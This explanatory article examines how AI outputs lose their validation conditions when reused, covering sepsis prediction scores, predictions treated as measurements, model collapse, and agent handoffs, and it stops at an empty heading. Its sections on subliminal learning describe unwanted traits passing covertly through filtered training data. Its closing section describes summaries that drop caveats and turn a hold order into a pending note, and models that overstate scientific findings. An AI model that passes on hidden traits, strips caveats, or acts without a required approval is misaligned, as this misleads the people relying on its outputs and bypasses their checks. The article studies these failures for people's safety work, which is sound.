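# Context stripping: how AI outputs lose their checks when another system reuses them

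## What a validation result covers, and how reuse leaves it behind

Context stripping is the reuse of an AI model's output without the conditions and checks under which its developers validated the model. Suppose a hospital tests a warning score on its own wards, where a nurse reads every alert before anyone acts on it. Later, another program pulls the scores from a database and uses them for different patients, with no nurse involved. The scores look the same, but the hospital's test covered only the original use, and nobody has tested the new one.

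Hospitals, banks and armed forces all run chains of this kind. In these chains, the upstream model is the system that produces the output, and the downstream pipeline is the series of software and people that takes that output as its input. A handoff is any point at which one system, agent or person passes a result to the next. In engineering, composition means joining separately built components.

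An intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which a developer says it built and tested a model. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, gives the example of a model that predicts flare-ups of the lung disease COPD over the next 12 months. Its intended use covers outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis, and excludes diagnosing the disease. Developers put such statements in a model card, a short document that also gives test results and limits. A provenance record, by contrast, is attached to a single output and identifies what produced it, from which inputs, when, and who reviewed it.

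Validation means testing that a model performs well enough for a stated use, on stated data, with stated safeguards. In conversation, people shorten this to "the model is validated", as if validation were a property of the model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to this wording in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which is about medical risk models. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so one successful test at one outside hospital is "only a snapshot". Even a model that had done well in tens of varied places would not be fully guaranteed to do well in the next.

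### A score, a threshold and a nurse

For example, software might estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for each patient on certain wards and update that score every hour. When the score reaches a set threshold, the software raises a flag, and a nurse opens the patient's chart and decides whether to call a doctor.

Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California, runs something close to this, though its score predicts deterioration in general (death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care). *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes how specially trained nurses watch the alerts remotely, review the chart, and phone a rapid-response nurse on the ward, who examines the patient and contacts the physician. Ward staff do not see the alerts, because too many alerts wear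 people out. Across 19 hospitals, patients who reached the alert threshold were less likely to die within 30 days where the program was running (adjusted relative risk 0.84). The study compared hospitals that had the whole program with hospitals that had none of it, so the lower risk can be credited only to the score, the remote nurses and the rapid-response teams together.

The validity conditions are whatever must hold for a validation result to apply. For the sepsis score there are six:

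- The score still comes from the model version that the hospital tested.
- The patients are like the patients in the test, and staff measure the inputs in the same way.
- Whoever reads the score takes it for what it is, a risk of sepsis within a certain number of hours.
- The threshold is the one that the hospital tested.
- A nurse reviews each flag before anyone acts on it.
- The test is recent enough that patients and treatment have not changed much.

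In software engineering, a contract is a guarantee written down with the assumptions it needs. These six are the assumptions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### The same flags, right 95.7% or 15.4% of the time

Suppose the flag has 90% sensitivity, meaning it goes up for 90% of the patients who develop sepsis, and 95% specificity, meaning it stays down for 95% of those who do not. On the wards where the hospital tested the flag, 20% of patients develop sepsis. That prevalence is high but realistic. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that over 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department of Duke University Hospital develop sepsis.

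The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 20% prevalence, the share of flags that are correct is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 81.8%. Of 10,000 patients, 2,000 develop sepsis, and 1,800 of them are flagged. Of the 8,000 who do not, 5% are also flagged, giving 400 false alarms. If the nurse's review removes four in five false alarms and no true ones, 80 false alarms remain alongside the 1,800 true flags, and 95.7% of the flags that reach a doctor are correct.

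The software also scores patients outside those wards, because scoring everyone is simpler than maintaining a list of exceptions. (Real systems also do this. Kaiser's score, for example, predicts deterioration among patients who want resuscitation if their heart stops, but the system also assigns it to patients with do-not-resuscitate orders.) All the flags go into a table, which a bed-planning program uses to hold an intensive-care bed for each flagged patient. Suppose the program plans for patients in for routine operations, 1% of whom develop sepsis, and no nurse has looked at their flags. Of 10,000 such patients, 100 develop sepsis, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 who don't develop sepsis, so 90 of the 585 flagged patients, or 15.4%, develop it.

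| Per 10,000 patients | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% prevalence, nurse reviews | 1,800 | 80 | 95.7% |
| 20% prevalence, no review | 1,800 | 400 | 81.8% |
| 1% prevalence, nurse reviews | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 1% prevalence, no review | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

The model has not changed anywhere in this table. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95% in every row.

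Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how much each loss matters. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of sepsis before the flag times sensitivity / (1 − specificity). That ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for the flag alone, and the nurse's review raises it fivefold, to 90. The odds of sepsis before the flag are 1 to 4 on the tested wards and 1 to 99 among the routine patients, so the change of population lowers the odds that a flag is right by a factor of about 25, compared with 5 for losing the nurse's review. Restoring the review would still leave more than half the flags wrong. Together, the two losses lower the odds by a factor of about 124, from 22.5 true flags for every false one to 5.5 false flags for every true one.

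A published sepsis algorithm shows the same effect. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* simulates the algorithm at the lowest and highest sepsis rates found across 409 US hospitals. An estimated 8.3% of its flags are right at 1.8% prevalence, and 40.25% at 12%. The effect can also occur within one hospital. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, counted sepsis in 6.5% of all adults who came to Duke's emergency department over six months of 2018, well below the 20% among those admitted through it. With 6.5% in the formula, the share of the example's unreviewed flags that are right falls from 81.8% to 55.6%, only because the flags are used for everyone who comes to the emergency department instead of for admitted patients.

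Two of the example's assumptions are too simple. Real reviewers also dismiss true alerts. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, includes a study in which a physician's confirmation raised specificity from 78.0% to 97.6% but cut sensitivity from 33.3% to 10.7%. The physicians removed about nine in ten false alerts and two in three true ones, though these fractions are rough because the study had only 84 patients. A downstream use whose only aim is to miss no one might do better with the raw flags, but that would need testing too.

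The other simplification is to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. They set the threshold at each of four health systems so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 5.9% of hospital visits involved sepsis, and 13% of the visits the model flagged were true cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 2.2% of visits involved sepsis, but 20% of the flagged visits were true cases. If only prevalence had differed, Michigan would have had the higher percentage of true cases among flagged visits. Specificity also differed, at 83% in Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest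 that the more complex patients at specialist centers are harder for the model to tell apart.

The Bayes calculation gives the effect of prevalence alone. It does not predict how a model will do on a new population, because its ability to tell cases apart can also change. In an ovarian cancer study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model was worse at telling malignant from benign tumors outside the cancer centers.

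A model's measured performance can depend more on the equipment than on the patients. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) When researchers compared patients matched on personal details and on hospital details such as the make of scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, because much of the model's apparent skill had come from how each hospital took its X-rays.

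### Losing the other conditions

A threshold can change without anyone deciding to change it. Kaiser first calculated its score on an external server, then on different servers, then inside Epic's records software. Escobar and colleagues write that the predicted risk stayed the same throughout, but the apparent threshold that the nurses used changed. Any other program with the old threshold written into its code would have started flagging a different set of patients.

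Thresholds also fail to carry over between sites. In the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients, which may explain part of the spread. Epic recommends starting with 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A program that applied 25 everywhere would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

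People can change a tool's effective thresholds by how they respond to its recommendations. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, consider a tool that scores defendants before trial, with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure if judges use its cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the recommendations only some of the time has in effect adopted different cut-offs, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge departs from them more in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may not hold at all.

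Readers can also misunderstand what a score measures. In Kaiser's system, a score of 5 means a risk of 8% or more over the next 12 hours, but a reader could easily take it to mean 5%. The Epic model's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities.

A validation result also depends, less obviously, on what counts as one flag. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model twice on the same 31,951 hospital stays, with the same threshold of 25. When they judged each stay by its highest score in the relevant period, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and 14.5% of its flags were right. When they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of flags were right. Both figures are correct, but a developer who applies the 14.5% to each row of an hourly table will expect more than three times as many true alerts as there are.

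The most dangerous misreading of this sort can happen even when the numbers are correct. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports on a model that predicts whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. Its fact sheet warns staff against what looks like an obvious use, deciding who gets an intensive-care bed. The outcomes in the data already include the effects of treatment. In 2015 researchers described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because those patients went straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A low predicted risk can therefore mean "safe, given intensive care", and a program that treated it as "does not need intensive care" would take away the care that made the prediction true.

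The human review is perhaps the easiest condition to lose, because it happens outside the software. Duke's program, Sepsis Watch, adds a patient to its treatment list only after the attending physician has independently confirmed the case. Sendak and colleagues state that the model never drove care on its own. The application's database stores the risk scores, and a program that read only those scores would miss the physicians' judgments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes another hospital, where nurses receive the alerts and pass about 55% of them on to physicians. A count of raw alerts there would be nearly twice the number passed on.

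Versions can also get mixed up. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were running version 2 of the Epic model and more than 100 were still running version 1. At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts switched to version 2 while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. Both versions produce a number from 0 to 100 for the same patient, so a query for "sepsis score" that picked up the wrong column would return plausible numbers. Version 2 performed better, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

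A validation result can also go out of date gradually. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that used it only for ranking would have noticed little change. But a program that multiplied the average score by the number of operations to forecast deaths would have predicted nearly three times as many as occurred in 2011.

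### Undeclared consumers

The bed-planning program in the example got the flags without anyone having to request them. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call such a program an "undeclared consumer" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, meaning a system that uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing.

A team writes its model's predictions to a log or a table, perhaps to help with debugging later, and sets no access controls. An engineer on another team, working to a deadline, needs a measure of how sick patients are and finds a column with a promising name. As Sculley and colleagues put it, "engineers will naturally use the most convenient signal at hand". The new program works, and nobody tells the first team that it uses their score. The second team now depends on a threshold, a patient group and a nurse that it doesn't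 know about.

Problems often arise when somebody improves the model. Sculley and colleagues imagine a score that has been running too high. The downstream system learned from the inflated values, so when the score's owners correct it without announcing the change, the downstream system suddenly starts making errors. The downstream team may also have trained a small model on top of the borrowed score to adapt it to a slightly different problem. Several such models stacked on one another form what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade.

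"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" attributes part of this loss of context to programs storing predictions as bare numbers, which carry no information about the model that produced them or how to use them. It argues that a robust system would include that information with each prediction. It also warns that undeclared consumers, which use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, are hard to detect unless someone designs the system to guard against them, with access restrictions or explicit service agreements.

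Neither Sculley and colleagues nor a recent review counts how common undeclared consumers are. The review, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 studies and cites six of them for the problem. It gives a hypothetical example in which a marketing team quietly reuses a model that judges the mood of customer-support messages. The model's owners change how it splits text into pieces, and the marketing reports become wrong without any error message. The mechanism is plausible, and a survey of declared consumers would miss undeclared ones, but the evidence so far comes from engineers' experience rather than measurement.

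### The portability trap

Deadlines explain why an engineer borrows a single column. Selbst and colleagues offer a broader reason, the portability trap, in which people reuse an algorithm designed for one social context in another and fail to see that it may mislead or do harm there.

Selbst and colleagues trace the trap to how programmers learn their trade. Code that works anywhere is more useful and elegant than code tied to one place, so programmers learn to leave out the setting. Machine learning makes this very easy because it sorts problems by the form of the task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all binary classification, so the same method appears to fit all three. That description leaves out the courts, banks and employers involved. A designer who includes them, for example by modeling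 how judges behave in one court system, gets a tool that suits that system but may not suit another. Selbst and colleagues accept this limit as a consequence of designing the tool properly.

Methods such as domain adaptation and transfer learning help move models between settings. Selbst and colleagues grant that these give a limited degree of portability, but object that they represent context only as a shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The hospital example suggests what this leaves out. A fall in prevalence from 20% to 1% is a shift of that kind, and anyone who knows about it can recompute the 15.4%. The nurse's absence is not such a shift, because it leaves the patients and the model's inputs unchanged and affects only what happens after the model raises a flag.

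Moving a model can be reasonable when it is tested again in the new setting. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) tested the Duke model on 205,005 past emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. The team ran this test before relying on the scores, so it re-established the validation conditions for the model itself. Because the study used past records, it tested the score but not the phone calls between nurses and physicians that accompanied it at Duke.

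### Bad models and tampering

Some failures look like context stripping to downstream users but have a different cause. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the usual example of a disappointing hospital model. When researchers tested it at a large academic center, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. It performed poorly at the task it was sold for, so keeping its context attached would not have helped much.

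We can tell the two apart by putting the output back where it came from and checking whether it works there. The flags in the example pass this test, since 95.7% of them are right on the original wards with the nurse. Epic's first model is a less clear case. Wong and colleagues list limited generalizability and the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input among the likely reasons for its results, and they note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally. These explanations point partly to a weak model and partly to hospitals applying a test result beyond the conditions it covered.

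Tukur and colleagues separate accidental failures from intentional attacks. Context stripping is an accidental failure, whereas tampering is an attack that changes the inputs, the model or the stored result, so a defender can look for the change. In the bed-planning case there is no change to find, because every flag in the table is exactly as the model raised it.

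## When predictions are reused as if they were measurements

The bed-planning program in the hospital example at least treated each sepsis flag as a forecast. Some downstream users treat predictions as real data and don't allow for errors in them. An analyst may load a column of predicted values into a statistics package, which handles it like any other column, and report the results as if someone had measured every case. A developer may train a new model on text that an older model wrote, as though people had written it.

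### Counting predictions as answers

Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of adults in a region smoke. It has the medical records of 10,000 adults drawn at random, and software that predicts from each record whether the person smokes. The software predicts yes for 30% of them.

An analyst who enters these predictions as if they were the adults' own answers will calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies:

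0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000), or 0.291 to 0.309

This formula accounts only for chance in which 10,000 adults the agency drew. It leaves out the software's mistakes, so the interval is too narrow. The interval is probably also centered on the wrong value, because mistakes rarely cancel out. If the software wrongly predicts yes more often than it wrongly predicts no, the center is too high, and more data will not correct it. With a million records, the interval would run from 0.299 to 0.301, around the same wrong value.

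Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for this with a small labeled sample, meaning cases for which the analyst has both the prediction and the truth. Their estimate of an average is

average prediction + average of (truth − prediction) in the labeled sample

and the 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

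where n is the number of labeled cases and N the number of cases with only a prediction.

Suppose the agency phones another 200 adults, drawn at random from the same region, and compares their answers with the software's predictions. The true answer minus the prediction averages −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.35. About 19 wrong yeses and 7 wrong noes would produce these figures, which would make the software right about 87% of the time. The estimate becomes 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, and the interval is 0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.35² / 200 + 0.21 / 10,000), or about 0.19 to 0.29, which does not overlap the naive interval.

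Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 phone calls. A million records would barely narrow the corrected interval, while 800 calls would cut its width almost in half. The predictions still help, because the agency would need about 290 calls to get the same precision without them.

The method assumes nothing about the software's accuracy, so bad predictions widen the interval but don't make it invalid. They can make it wider than an interval computed from the labeled cases alone. A later version called PPI++ therefore gives the predictions less weight when they carry little information.

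Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven real datasets where they knew the truth, and the naive interval missed the true value in all seven. One dataset came from published research in which biologists asked whether certain chemical modifications occur more often in the disordered parts of proteins. The biologists used AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and treated its predictions across hundreds of thousands of sites as observations. When Angelopoulos and colleagues reanalyzed some of these data, the naive interval was far too narrow and greatly overstated the association. The association was real, and the corrected method needed 316 labeled sites to establish it, compared with 799 without the predictions.

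Analysts also use predicted values as explanatory variables, for example when they estimate income or road density from satellite images and then test how it relates to another variable. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, found that naive estimates, which treat predictions as measurements, were sometimes off by a third or more in their experiments. The bias often made associations look stronger, contrary to the common assumption that noisy data only weakens them and so makes naive estimates cautious.

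### Correcting a model with its own training data

The correction works only if the labeled sample accurately reflects the model's errors. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so its errors on training cases understate its errors on new ones.

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) measured the damage using data on 46,418 places where the true average house price was known. They estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. In each of 200 runs, they hid the price at all but 1,000 of the places under study, trained a model to predict price, and calculated corrected 90% intervals. They then counted how often the intervals contained the true value. This rate, called coverage, should have been about 90%.

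In one version, the model learned only from separate places, and coverage for the three relationships stayed between 89% and 96.5%. In the other version, the training data also included the 1,000 labeled places that the correction relied on. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. Its effect depended on how much of the training data the analyst reused:

| Separate places in the training data | Share of training data reused | Coverage, income | Coverage, night lights | Coverage, road length |
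| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 | 4% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 4,600 | 18% | 83.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 88.0% |

In the worst case, the interval for income was less than a third as wide as the one from the labeled places alone. An analyst who did not know about the overlap would have thought this interval was the best result.

Song and colleagues warn that no statistical test can establish that the model and the labeled sample are independent. The analyst has to know which cases the developers trained the model on, and a bare column of predictions does not include that information.

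### Why an earlier correction fails

Wang, McCormick and Leek had already proposed a correction in 2020. They also start from a small labeled sample, which they use to model how the truth relates to the prediction. They then use that model to adjust the predictions for everyone else and run the analysis on the adjusted values.

Motwani and Witten (2024) show in *Revisiting inference after prediction* that this adjustment generally estimates the wrong quantity. Suppose the health agency wants to know how smoking relates to income. The adjustment is based on how true smoking relates to predicted smoking, and ignores income. In its simplest form, it multiplies the naive slope by the covariance of truth and prediction divided by the variance of the predictions. If smoking falls with income but the software's predictions are unrelated to income, the naive slope is zero, so the adjusted slope is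 also zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by calculating the slope twice in the labeled sample, once from the true answers and once from the predictions, and adding the difference to the naive slope. In the smoking example, this correction restores the true slope.

Motwani and Witten found that the 2020 correction works if the model exactly matches the true regression function, meaning that its prediction always equals the average outcome among people with the same characteristics. Training the model on the same population does not guarantee this match. A model that did match would not need the correction, because the naive analysis would also be right.

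The flaw was easy to miss because the 2020 method seemed to produce about the right number of false positives in simulations with 300 labeled and 300 unlabeled cases, the sizes used in the original paper. When Motwani and Witten increased the sample sizes, the method produced too many, and the problem grew with the amount of data. Larger samples narrow the confidence interval around a slightly wrong value until the interval no longer includes the right one.

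### The labeled sample must represent the new population

Prediction-powered inference requires trusting the labeled sample instead of the model. If the agency phones 200 patients of a lung clinic instead of 200 random adults, it may find almost no errors, because lung doctors record smoking carefully. The correction would then be close to zero, and the estimate would go back to about 0.30, even though the method looks rigorous.

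Song and colleagues tested this kind of failure by making expensive places 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be in the labeled sample. Every method they tried gave biased answers, including the traditional one that ignores predictions. Comparing the labeled and unlabeled cases on known characteristics can reveal some differences, but not a difference in the outcome, which nobody has measured in the unlabeled cases.

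If analysts know how the populations differ, they can sometimes adjust for it. Kluger and colleagues handle samples that deliberately include more of some groups, provided the analyst knows each case's chance of selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover cases where only the outcome's frequency has changed. They used labeled images from 2013 to count plankton in 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images, and their interval contained the true count.

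In the sepsis example from the previous section, the estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of adjustment. The software flags 5.85% of routine patients, although only 1% develop sepsis. On the original wards, it flags 22% and 20% develop sepsis, so an analyst who borrowed the average error from those wards would subtract two percentage points and report 3.85%. Borrowing the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate instead gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is exactly 1%. But with a specificity of 94% among routine patients rather than 95%, the same formula would give a rate slightly below zero. It is safer to label some of the new patients.

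### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller or cheaper model. They remove anything unwanted from the teacher's output and then use the rest like any other data. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

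van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They gave the teacher a trait through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. The prompt might tell it that it loves owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random numbers, and a filter discarded everything except correctly formatted numbers. A fresh copy of the same base model trained on 10,000 of these sequences, while a control copy trained on sequences from a model with no such prompt. Finally, the researchers asked both students about their favorites.

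In one of the largest effects, a control student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student whose teacher had a system prompt favoring Trump did so in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Other results were much weaker. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. The training also unintentionally lowered Qwen's rate of valid answers to the animal question from about 99% to about 50%.

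*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment on how number sequences pass a teacher model's preference to a student. Using small models, researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones that kept less and less of the original. Sequences with numbers resampled from the teacher's distribution still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the signal therefore seems to lie in how often the teacher produces each number, which a filter that inspects one sequence at a time cannot detect. The numbers can probably carry a preference because the student and teacher started as the same model, so a change that makes the student copy the teacher's number frequencies also moves its other preferences toward the teacher's.

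This fits the finding that the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a test with two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and three animals, in which neither model picked up the other's preference. Qwen students trained on data from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before training. So the same file of numbers can be harmless for one student and not for another, and nobody can tell which without knowing what model wrote it. Even that may not be enough when the data is ordinary text, since Aden-Ali and colleagues found in 2026 that text can carry a trait between different architectures.

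Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a serious argument that all this matters less than it seems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties the effect to LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompts matched and 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

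Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. For anyone testing a student, though, dependence on the prompt is a problem, because a test with the wrong prompt can miss the trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, showed this in chains of ten models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activations still showed traces of the preference. The untrained model never mentioned owls under the default prompt either, so a tester using an empty prompt would have seen no difference. (The percentages may be higher than usual, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three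 teachers for how much of their output passed the filter.)

Better filters help only somewhat. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) evaluates methods that trace a trait to particular training examples and remove those examples. Removing as little as 10% of the examples sometimes worked well, but not consistently. The most effective method removed individual tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. This requires access to those other teachers, and so some idea of which trait to look for.

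Testing for the teacher's own trait can also miss the effect. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes shifts more toward a related trait than toward the teacher's own. Transfer can occur even when the training data contains none of the teacher's output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model only scored the student's attempts, and its preference passed to the student through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different models.

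### Models trained on their own output

Training on model output can also cause later models to lose rare information. Suppose one radiology report in 1,000 mentions a rare finding, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. If a developer samples 1,000 reports from it to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the finding, and the next model may never learn it. Repeated over generations, losses like this lead to model collapse, in which each model is worse than the last. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with an article in *Nature* in 2024.

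Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues had already replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that most of the early studies threw away the old data at every step. The team trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when the team added the output to the original data.

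They also proved a version of this for linear models. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds an error of the same size, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, new output makes up a shrinking part of the whole, and the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. A growing training set is not enough to keep it bounded if all the data is synthetic. Even if the set grows at the same rate, the added errors then shrink only as 1/i, and their sum has no limit.

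Keeping the real data does not prevent every loss. In an experiment with face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses faded from the generated images.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to conclude the opposite, that collapse persists with mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Much of the disagreement comes from defining "collapse" differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and finds that the mixed one is worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing over the generations. A model can be somewhat worse than it would have been with only real data without getting steadily worse with each generation.

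The share of real data also does not reliably predict that steady decline. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, points out that the real share falls toward zero even when data accumulates, yet errors stay bounded. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable under full replacement in a simple statistical model, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Developers can also keep collecting new real data, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) calculates how much weight the new data needs to prevent collapse.

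The most detailed results on medical records come from He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on 216,307 real radiology reports, then trained four more generations, each only on the previous generation's output. Every generation started from the same base model, so any decline had to come from the data. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation. The rate of false reassurance, where a report sounds reassuring but misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%.

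Routine quality checks could miss this decline. The models got about 45 times worse at predicting real clinical notes while becoming more confident about their own synthetic text, so a hospital that tested a model on data like its training data would have seen an improvement. In a separate experiment with eye-clinic notes, vocabulary more than tripled, which also looks like progress, but many of the new words were irrelevant and clinical terms became rarer.

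These experiments used full replacement, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already shown to be harmful. Real hospitals keep their old records, and doctors edit many of the new AI-written ones, so the figures describe a worst case. When He and colleagues tried remedies, producing more synthetic data did not prevent the collapse, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved the variety of the records. A hospital can deliberately mix in real data only if it knows which records a person wrote.

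## How caveats and conditions are lost between language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or email. Agents mostly hand work to one another as text, which has room for caveats, unlike a column of numbers. One agent writes a report or a plan, and the next continues from it. An agent working alone also hands work to itself on long tasks, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the history reaches that limit, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex automatically replace most of it with a summary that the model writes, which developers call compaction.

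Suppose a company wants its agents to send a report to a supplier by 5 p.m. A reviewing agent finds no customer data in two of the three attachments but can't open the third. It also finds a company policy that the security team must approve anything sent outside the company, and no sign of an approval. It concludes that the report probably contains no customer data, but that nobody should send it until the security team approves. A second agent shortens this to "No customer data found. Security approval still open. Next step: send by 5 p.m." The agent that controls the email account sees only those three sentences.

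The summary omits the uncertainty about the third attachment. It also omits the sources of its claims, so the emailing agent can't tell that one is based on two files and the other on company policy. Finally, it replaces an order not to send with a remark that approval is pending.

### Summaries that claim too much

Qualifications can disappear in a single summary. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten leading models summarize scientific abstracts and articles. The models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Some were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to overgeneralize, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. Asking for accuracy made the problem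 worse, about doubling it according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Newer models did worse than older ones, but all of them date from early 2025 or before, so today's rates may differ.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of overgeneralization, the generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Scientists write this way too, and models often adopt the style in summaries. The statin example leaves out which patients took the drug, for how long and how much it helped them. An agent that reads only the summary can't tell which population the result covers.

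### A confidence score or the alternatives behind it

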